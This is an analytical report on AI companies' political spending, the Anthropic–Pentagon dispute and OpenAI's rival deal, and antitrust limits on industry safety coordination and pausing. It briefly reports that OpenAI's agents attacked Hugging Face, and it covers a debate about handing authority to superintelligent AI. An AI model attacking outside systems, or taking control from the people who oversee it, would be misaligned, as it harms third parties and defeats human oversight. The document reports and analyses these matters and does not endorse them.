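Leading the Future concentrated on primaries, where it thought its money would do more to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. It spent $27.4 million on them, according to TechCrunch's count, as summarized in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. It then put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

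The record of 41 wins out of 48 is poor evidence that the network can decide elections, since most of those candidates would have won without help. Spending on safe candidates may still be a sensible use of money, because it buys goodwill with future legislators.

Most of the candidates the network took risks on lost. Its Republican committee and a new, closely allied committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham lost to a Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Two House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost after the Republican committee spent more than $500,000 supporting each of them.

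Public First had its best results with Democrats. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly won her primary in March with more than $1.6 million in support from the network. Several Republicans backed by Public First lost.

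Democrats made gains across the country, and most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI camp had backed them, so the defeats do not show what voters think of preemption. The evidence that AI itself had become unpopular is stronger. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But a vote against a data centre may be about electricity bills, and it gives legislators little guidance on how to regulate frontier models.

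Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Republican strategists drew a similar lesson. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said her party's talk of beating China had failed to persuade voters (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear their voters on this issue more than they fear the super PACs.

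Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, has pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a group needs far fewer allies to block a federal law than to pass one. But the politicians Leading the Future backs may not stay on its side. The group spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after he won.

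Both networks focus on a single issue, so their spending is easy to identify. Musk, who controls a frontier developer, spent more than $445 million on the same elections, almost four times what the two networks spent together, but totals for "AI money" usually leave this out.

### Asking for rules while funding their opponents

In September 2026 Brockman signed a voluntary safety agreement with the White House on OpenAI's behalf, while Leading the Future, the group he had funded, was supporting candidates who oppose restrictions on AI. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed in June to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "want to pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks.

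Brockman has argued that being in favour of AI doesn't mean being against regulation. He told WIRED that he wanted to support politicians who back AI although it is unpopular, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* (2026). Leading the Future says it wants a strong national framework, a stated goal that is compatible with OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules. But the group's choice of targets is better evidence of its aims than what it says, and its main target was the co-author of a state law that OpenAI now says it supported.

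OpenAI defended itself in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), saying that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor could see into its operations.

Transformer found a closer connection between OpenAI and the network. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had given advice when the network was being set up. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, wrote in a text message in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders, and later that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future deny that the company paid anything. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, its president, which would mean that even someone running part of the network didn't distinguish Brockman's money from the company's.

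OpenAI's staff made the distinction hard to maintain. They had challenged Lehane about the group in May, and some warned in internal messages that the company would lose people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط* (2026), an Arabic summary of a Semafor report. In September the New York Times reported that the Brockmans had dropped a pledge of a second $25 million. Brockman told colleagues that the group had become a distraction and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026). Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again. Competition for researchers had restrained OpenAI's president when election law did not limit his donations, but only after the Brockmans had given the first $25 million.

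The coalition was already under strain because OpenAI had moved towards supporting state safety laws, while another group that Andreessen Horowitz funds still opposed them. Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did. Leading the Future was therefore praising laws that some of its donors disliked, while also spending against candidates whom another donor's employees admired.

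Critics accuse Anthropic of something similar. HR NEWS describes a contest between two parts of the AI industry in which Anthropic, just before its stock-market listing, is paying for the side that wants more rules. The White House adviser David Sacks had already accused the company of seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic answered in February that good rules would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency laws should apply only to developers of the most powerful models. The second point is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but it doesn't address rivals of Anthropic's own size.

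When Anthropic announced the February gift, it said its aims included opposing preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Public First was still campaigning against preemption in October, when Anthropic's own draft bill, which contained a preemption clause, became public.

Both companies also fall short of standards they set for others. OpenAI wrote on 1 June that advocacy groups should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing (disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one). Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. Anthropic asks AI developers to be open with the public, and it announced both of its own gifts, but it gave the $40 million to an organisation that doesn't have to disclose its other donors.

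## Public accusations between companies

Companies also accuse each other in advertisements, posts on X, interviews and leaked staff memos, without asking voters, judges or officials to act. These accusations need no legal standing, and a chief executive can publish one in a few minutes.

A public accusation can have large effects. People can switch chatbots quickly, so a story that makes one company look untrustworthy can send its users to another. Researchers choose employers partly by reputation, which is how OpenAI's staff were able to restrain Brockman's election spending. Officials who already distrust a company may treat a new charge as confirmation. Sacks saw Anthropic as part of a network of "AI doomers" months before he accused it of regulatory capture, according to Mint. A company that criticises a rival also invites others to hold it to the same standard, which may limit what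 it can do later.

### Cheap claims and costly ones

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that an action is evidence of a quality only if it is harder or more expensive for people who lack that quality. A big advertising budget is therefore poor evidence of honesty, because dishonest advertisers pay the same price for airtime as honest ones.

A company gives better evidence that it means what it says when it gives up revenue, signs a contract that a customer can enforce, or accepts punishment from a powerful official, because an insincere company will usually avoid these. This holds only if the loss is real and the company expects it. A company that promises to stay out of a business it was never going to enter gives up nothing.

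US law slightly discourages some false claims, since a company can sue a competitor over false advertising. Courts generally exempt opinions and exaggerations that nobody would take literally, so most of what AI executives say about each other carries no legal risk.

### Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. On 4 February Anthropic released commercials made for the Super Bowl. In each, a person asks for advice, and an actor playing the chatbot starts to help and then breaks into a sales pitch. In one, a man who wants to get on better with his mother hears about a dating site for meeting older women. The commercials didn't name ChatGPT. Their slogan was that ads were coming to AI but not to Claude.

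Altman replied on X the same day. He called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI had promised to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. He added that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people and blocked companies it disliked, including OpenAI, from using its coding tool.

Altman was right on the narrow point that OpenAI's published rules excluded exactly what the commercials showed. Anthropic made a better argument in its post *Claude is a space to think*, writing that a company paid by advertisers has a reason to keep people talking and to loosen its own limits over time. That was a forecast nobody could check in February 2026.

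Anthropic gave up fairly little revenue by promising to keep ads out of Claude, because it earned most of its money from businesses and subscribers and had far fewer free users than OpenAI to show ads to. It also left itself room to reverse the decision, promising only to explain its reasons if it did. Such a position can weaken, as Altman's did. In 2024 he told an audience at Harvard that combining ads with AI was "uniquely unsettling" and that he thought of ads as a last resort. OpenAI then gained hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing, and ads became worth a great deal to it.

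The commercials won some customers. The bank BNP Paribas estimated that Claude's daily users rose 11% after the game, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT, CNBC reported. The commercials did not change OpenAI's product. On 9 February, the day after the game, OpenAI began testing labelled ads below the answers, as it had said it would. The main effect on OpenAI was that Altman had repeated its rule to a much larger audience, which would make breaking it more embarrassing.

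### Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon three weeks later had much higher stakes. Claude was running on the military's classified networks under a $200 million contract. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

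On 26 February, Amodei (2026) explained Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to control them. Amodei also disclosed that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its limits. He pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger and the second treated Claude as essential.

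The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the label and said every military contractor would have to cut all commercial ties with the company. Losing those ties could have cost Anthropic much more than losing the contract, because the cloud companies that sell Claude and supply its computing power also work for the military. The formal order of 3 March was narrower. It gave the department 180 days to remove Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in the department's work.

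Amodei knew about both threats when he refused, so his position was costly by Spence's test. A company that only wanted credit for having principles could have signed the Pentagon's wording and published the principles anyway. The refusal doesn't show that Anthropic drew its limits in the right place, and politics makes the dispute harder to interpret. Before the 2024 election, Amodei had compared Trump to a feudal warlord. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, thought the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's "general political vibe" and wanted to destroy its business, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

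### OpenAI's agreement

Altman started his own talks with the Pentagon the day after Hegseth met Amodei. That week he publicly supported Anthropic's limits, and he told the Pentagon not to apply the label. Hours after Hegseth announced the label, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks.

OpenAI claimed the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a ban on high-stakes automated decisions. The table compares Anthropic's exceptions with the wording of OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company expanded on 2 March.

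| Subject | What Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's wording, 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where it is legal | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as existing law defines the limits | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from companies | Part of its objection to mass surveillance | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking with such data |
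| Fully autonomous weapons | None for now | None where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No change |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No exclusion | No exclusion | They need a separate agreement |

The first version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract mostly forbade what the law already forbade, but Anthropic had complained that the law allowed too much. The weapons clause still has this weakness because the department writes its own policy on human control. OpenAI replies that the contract holds the department to today's rules even if they change. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Charlie Bullock thought this was plausible for the surveillance laws but not for the department's policies.

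OpenAI also relied on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, not on weapons, software screens users' requests, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances stay involved. These measures could stop abuses that a contract can only punish afterwards. They are less complete than OpenAI suggested, since a weapon with a network connection could in principle receive its targets from a model in the cloud.

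OpenAI also accused other laboratories of having "reduced or removed" their models' safeguards for national security work and relied on usage policies instead. Its head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said this of Anthropic by name. If she is right, Anthropic needed its contract terms more than OpenAI did because it had fewer technical limits. Amodei's statement mentions custom models for national security customers, which is consistent with her claim but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI says that secrecy rules prevent it from publishing its whole contract, so outsiders cannot check which company got the better protection, and The Intercept (2026) advised readers not to expect any proof.

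### "Safety theater" and the apology

Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Amodei sent his staff a memo of about 1,600 words. He called OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described its employees as gullible. He also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and accused him of giving Trump "dictator-style praise". The Information, a technology news site, published the memo on 4 March.

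The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views, but he did not withdraw any particular claim. Altman said the same day that it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. In *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, Nolan (2026) took this as a reply to Amodei. The insult to OpenAI's staff was unfair and a tactical mistake, because many of them had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

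The dispute affected customers and staff. Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store while critics were urging people to leave ChatGPT. Leo Gao, an OpenAI alignment researcher, publicly dismissed the company's extra restrictions as "window dressing". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal.

Public criticism also changed a contract. On 2 March OpenAI added surveillance terms to its Pentagon deal, and Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) reported. Amodei's memo can't have been the reason, because it leaked two days later. His statement of 26 February is a more likely cause. It described how the government could buy personal data, the gap that OpenAI later closed, and critics and OpenAI employees pressed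 the same point over the weekend. This specific argument, which other people could repeat, seems to have had more effect than the insults.

### Who defended Anthropic in court

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the government had used two laws against it. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories, who included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, argued that punishing one leading developer would damage American competitiveness in AI. They signed in a personal capacity, so the brief committed neither employer. Nearly 900 employees of the two companies had also signed an open letter asking their leaders not to let the government use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

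Microsoft (2026) filed in its own name the next day. It had built Claude into products it sells to the military, and it complained that the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but had given contractors no time. It also warned that the government might use such labels against companies in ordinary contract disputes. The government had publicly issued a comparable order only once, under a related law, against a foreign company, Acronis AG.

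Microsoft asked for less than Anthropic wanted. It supported a temporary pause for existing contracts and cited OpenAI's agreement as a sign that Anthropic and the Pentagon could settle. But it also told the court that AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or start a war without human control. As a major military supplier, Microsoft risked more by writing this in a case against its own customer than it would have by posting on X.

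The courts ruled differently on the two labels. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin set aside one of them. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found that a supplier enforcing its contract terms in good faith was not one. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The law behind that label covers "any person" who may "manipulate" how a product works. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had done so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter. Contractors must therefore still keep Claude out of work the order covers.

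Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

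### Defending a competitor and taking its business

OpenAI opposed the label the government gave Anthropic, and it also took over the kind of work Anthropic had lost. The two choices were mostly separate. The contract became available because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and another supplier could have taken it even without the label. Opposing the label therefore cost OpenAI little revenue.

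The label threatened every developer by setting a precedent. For example, if a company saw a 2% chance that the government would one day use the same power against it, at a cost of $20 billion, the precedent's expected cost to that company would be $400 million, twice the value of Anthropic's contract. Altman acknowledged this danger when he said that such a fight "clearly exposes us to some risk", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*.

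Competitors could benefit from Anthropic's lawsuit without contributing to it, since a victory would protect all of them. Microsoft had a further reason to act, because it would have to rebuild its products if the label took effect. OpenAI did not have this reason, because its products did not contain Claude, but its chief executive still criticised the label in public and in private. This lost him some goodwill, although the Pentagon could hardly punish OpenAI while it needed a replacement for Claude.

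Taking the contract also made the label easier to defend, because the Pentagon could treat Anthropic more harshly once it had another leading supplier. OpenAI answered that a quick deal would calm the dispute, and it asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic. Altman said that OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if the deal led to de-escalation, and that otherwise people would keep calling the company rushed and careless. The government formalised the label three days later and then defended it in court for months, so the deal failed by his own test. Altman may have believed the deal would work, but it also won OpenAI a valuable customer.

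If OpenAI and Google had both refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's position would have been much stronger. But each would have had a good reason to accept if the other refused, and an agreement between them to refuse would have raised questions under competition law.

The September ruling gives rivals more reason to defend Anthropic than they had in March. OpenAI's product also has a built-in limit, software that blocks forbidden requests. The department has agreed to this software, but the court's reasoning could let a later defence secretary label it a supply-chain risk. Seventeen former national security officials made a broader argument in a filing reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They wrote that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can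 lead to such a label.

### The argument over handing decisions to AI

By November the same companies were arguing about a more distant question, and the claims had become much easier to make. On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei thought people would, and should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI instead of fighting to keep it. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson disputed this, saying that Amodei had consistently argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

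Rivals had already begun to set themselves apart. Altman said earlier in the month that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over their future was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Neither named Anthropic. Ball, who had defended Anthropic in March and now worked for OpenAI, told Axios that the idea of a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles". He added that only some of the people who expected a handover thought it was good.

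These remarks could help OpenAI and Meta win customers and political allies at the expense of Anthropic, which had gone public a week earlier. But competitors also worried privately that talk of ceding control would turn politicians against the whole industry. A company with that fear would want to distance itself from Anthropic even if it expected to win no customers.

In a reply on X the same day, published in full by NDTV Profit, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI, since neither efficiency nor security justifies giving up self-determination. He distinguished this from letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, about which he had mixed views. He wrote that the slogans of "some AI CEOs" were "vibes-based commercial and political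 positioning", because their products automated just as much as Anthropic's.

His earlier remarks fit that distinction less well than he acknowledged. In February he told the New York Times that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. This can be read as a remark about tasks. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order people around. That prediction is close to what his critics described, though it wasn't a recommendation, and his post didn't address it.

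The countercharge of empty positioning has more support. Altman and Wang defended human control in general terms, without committing to stop automating anything. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier, which shows how much independence OpenAI was already giving its models. Amodei's claim that no other company had risked its future over autonomous weapons is also a fair description of February, although OpenAI would say it got similar limits without the fight.

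But Anthropic's own conduct is open to the same objection. The company disclosed in its listing documents that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that each version of Claude speeds up work on the next. Amodei wrote that Anthropic thinks it would be unsafe to let Claude create one new model after another "without meaningful human supervision or understanding". This comes closest, of everything the three men said in November, to a standard that outsiders could apply. It would become a commitment that constrained Anthropic if the company defined meaningful supervision and let someone else check whether its engineers still provided it.

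## What competition law lets rivals do together

A limit on how freely AI may build its own successors would work better if every frontier developer followed it, but developers that agreed on one could break US antitrust law. They could, however, lawfully campaign together for a law, even one that would put a competitor out of business.

### Campaigning together against a rival

The protection for joint campaigns comes from a fight between railways and truckers, much like the one Stigler studied. Around 1950 a group of eastern railways hired a public relations firm to turn voters and legislators against long-distance trucks, and the firm passed off some of its material as the work of independent groups. The truckers sued. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, does not cover attempts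 to influence legislation, even if their only purpose is to destroy a competitor. The justices reasoned that a government has to hear what people want and that people have a constitutional right to petition it.

*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to requests to the executive branch, and a 1972 case extended it to courts and agencies. The result, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, covers Meta's letter to Bonta and would have covered a joint letter from Meta and xAI. OpenAI complained in April 2026 that Musk and Zuckerberg were working together, but the two men were free to plan a lawsuit or a lobbying campaign jointly. The doctrine does not directly cover a joint takeover bid, because a bid is not a request to the government.

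It does not protect a sham either. In the 1972 case, a group of trucking companies had allegedly opposed their competitors' licence applications whether or not they had grounds. They could profit from the delay and expense even if they lost every time. *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993) set a strict test for single lawsuits. A court asks whether any reasonable litigant could have expected to win and looks at the plaintiff's motive only if the answer is no, so a plausible case isn't a sham even if it was brought out of spite. Musk's charity claims would easily count as plausible, since the judge called the existence of a trust a "toss-up" and let a jury hear them.

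The difference in treatment makes sense because a legislator, official or judge can refuse when companies ask for a rule that hurts a rival, but when companies agree on a rule among themselves, nobody else has to approve it.

### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Musk's claim that OpenAI's investors had agreed not to fund xAI relied on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company therefore cannot break Section 1 by slowing down on its own. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI did slow down on its own in 2026, when it paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks.

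Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. But they condemn a few kinds outright, or "per se", including price-fixing and agreements to limit output. In a per se case, the plaintiff has to prove that the agreement existed, and the companies may not argue that it was justified. Defendants win most rule-of-reason cases, so the choice of test often decides the result. Companies that lose can owe private plaintiffs three times their damages.

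Good intentions may not save an agreement between rivals, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the country, so an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous in its field.

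The ruling still lets companies argue that a safety rule improves competition, for example by helping buyers compare products they can't inspect. That argument suits a rule requiring tests of how often a model leaks customers' data. It is much weaker for a rule meant to stop models from helping someone make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would not be customers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient when a danger is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but doubts that a developer's general counsel would want to spend years in litigation to find out.

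### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

Sharing information about cyber threats carries little antitrust risk. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The statement covered technical material such as the signatures of known attacks, but not prices, customers, output or plans. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 then exempted such exchanges from antitrust law.

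The warnings about distillation that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange are a harder case, because some of the suspects are competitors. The companies have a precedent from 1925, when the Supreme Court let cement makers share information to protect themselves from fraudulent orders. But if the three companies agreed to refuse any account that one of them had blocked, a Chinese developer could call it a boycott. They would be safer sharing the warnings and deciding separately what to do. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, declined to give a view on the arrangement but said that his team monitored such things (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

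A common testing standard is usually lawful too, and courts judge it under the rule of reason. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain that limit, though a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well.

Companies that write a standard may write it to exclude a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. Many states routinely turned that code into law, but the Supreme Court refused the steel makers Noerr-Pennington protection, which shields lobbying of government from antitrust liability, because they had lobbied a private body with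 a financial interest in the outcome. An AI standard that only closed models could pass would invite the same kind of lawsuit from developers of open-weight models.

The risk rises sharply if companies agree not to release models that fail the test, because they are then promising each other to keep some products off the market. They could argue that customers gain from knowing that every model on sale has passed, and a court might accept this if the test were public, objective and open to everyone. The risk would be greater still if they enforced the test against outsiders. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas association refused to approve a heater, and its member utilities refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer could sue under the per se rule. Later cases have narrowed that rule, but a similar case could arise in AI. Microsoft and Google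 both build models and run clouds, and they could refuse to host a competitor's model that lacked a certificate.

An agreement to delay training is the riskiest of the four. It looks like a plain limit on output, and the per se rule may apply whatever the companies' reasons. Much depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until the problem is under control. Felstead ranks three versions of it:

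- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. There is no agreement, so there is little legal risk.
- Each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's products.
- The developers sign a formal agreement with each other. This runs a serious risk of per se treatment.

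Commitments, notices, checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but in court they would also be the best evidence that competitors had agreed to restrict output.

OpenAI promises in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to help it instead, which could also break Section 1. Stopping alone would be lawful. Felstead thinks the promise to help is the problem, because the other project would presumably have to agree to it.

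### The lawsuit over a public agreement

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Six days later four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the Northern District of California, seeking triple damages and an injunction. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, they allege an illegal agreement to slow down that rivals "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

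The plaintiffs cite no internal documents and rely on Amodei's essay, the executives' replies and press reports. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and the per se rule doesn't require them to. They treat Amodei's remark that some conversations would need an antitrust waiver as proof that he knew the risk. A request to the government for a waiver is protected as a petition, but the Supreme Court said in *Pennington* that a judge may let jurors hear about protected lobbying if it helps to explain the purpose of other conduct. A company that wants to ask officials whether a plan is lawful therefore has some reason to ask in private.

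The case's obvious weakness is its evidence of an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has had to contain facts that suggest one, because competitors often act alike without agreeing to. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, but he specifically promised to copy the practice of giving outside evaluators access to the company, which doesn't limit output. OpenAI's pause also followed the Hugging Face attack, which gave it a reason to stop training regardless of what its rivals did. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be records they haven't seen. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, and the plaintiffs can demand records of those talks if the case survives an early motion to dismiss.

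### Ways to get permission

Companies that want more certainty have several options.

| Route | Who provides it | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department | Its view of one specific plan, before the companies carry it out | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| Collaboration guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | A general account of what the agencies will challenge | Courts don't have to follow them |
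| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Existing law | Rule of reason for joint research, and actual instead of triple damages after notifying the government | Excludes agreements that restrict output |
| Statutory exemption | Congress | Immunity for whatever conduct Congress lists | Needs a new law, which could shelter more than its authors intended |
| Government mandate | Congress, or an agency it empowers | Companies obey the law instead of agreeing with each other | No federal law requires a pause |

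The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. They have since begun to write a replacement, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The agencies could use new guidelines to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Such guidelines would not have stopped the consumers' lawsuit, although a judge might find them persuasive.

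The research act fits joint testing well but gives little protection to a pause, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also describes its protection as only partial. Felstead wants Congress to amend the act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and a right of review.

Congress has come closest to acting on the sharing of threat information. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a Bloomberg source who said the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. The House version of that bill would also extend to 2035 the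 2015 cybersecurity act, which otherwise expires on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that the defence bill had stalled in the Senate, where a vote to begin debate failed in July.

A mandate would remove the problem most cleanly, but a request from the White House is not a mandate. In September 2026 several companies signed an accord at the White House, promising to meet regularly and set safety standards. Trump called it "morally binding", and it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Oil companies tried to rely on similar encouragement in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), arguing that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court replied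 that officials could not grant immunity that Congress had not authorised.

### The argument over an exemption

Amodei and Altman disagreed about how much government permission AI companies needed to coordinate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. He asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The next day Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Both can be right, because Altman was talking about evaluators, monitoring and shared safety standards, which are mostly lawful now, whereas Amodei also wanted companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress.

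Antitrust officials were skeptical of an exemption. Ferguson said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room and offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who held that post under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption and said companies don't have to coordinate to make their products safe.

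Ferguson's suspicion makes economic sense. Suppose that four leading developers each spend $20 billion a year on training, largely to keep up with each other. If all four cut this by a quarter, each saves $5 billion and none loses customers to the other three, but their customers wait longer for better models. A fifth developer that did not cut back would break up this arrangement, unless new regulations kept it out of the market. That is why an exemption combined with new rules worries him more than either alone.

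Critics can point to Amodei's essay, which says coordinated pacing would let companies do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That assurance is practical, because no company wants to be the only one to slow down, but members of a cartel want the same assurance. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the Canadian developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Cohere competes with the companies that would have written the rules, so his objection is also self-interested. Hanley and Rao, who don't run a competitor, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

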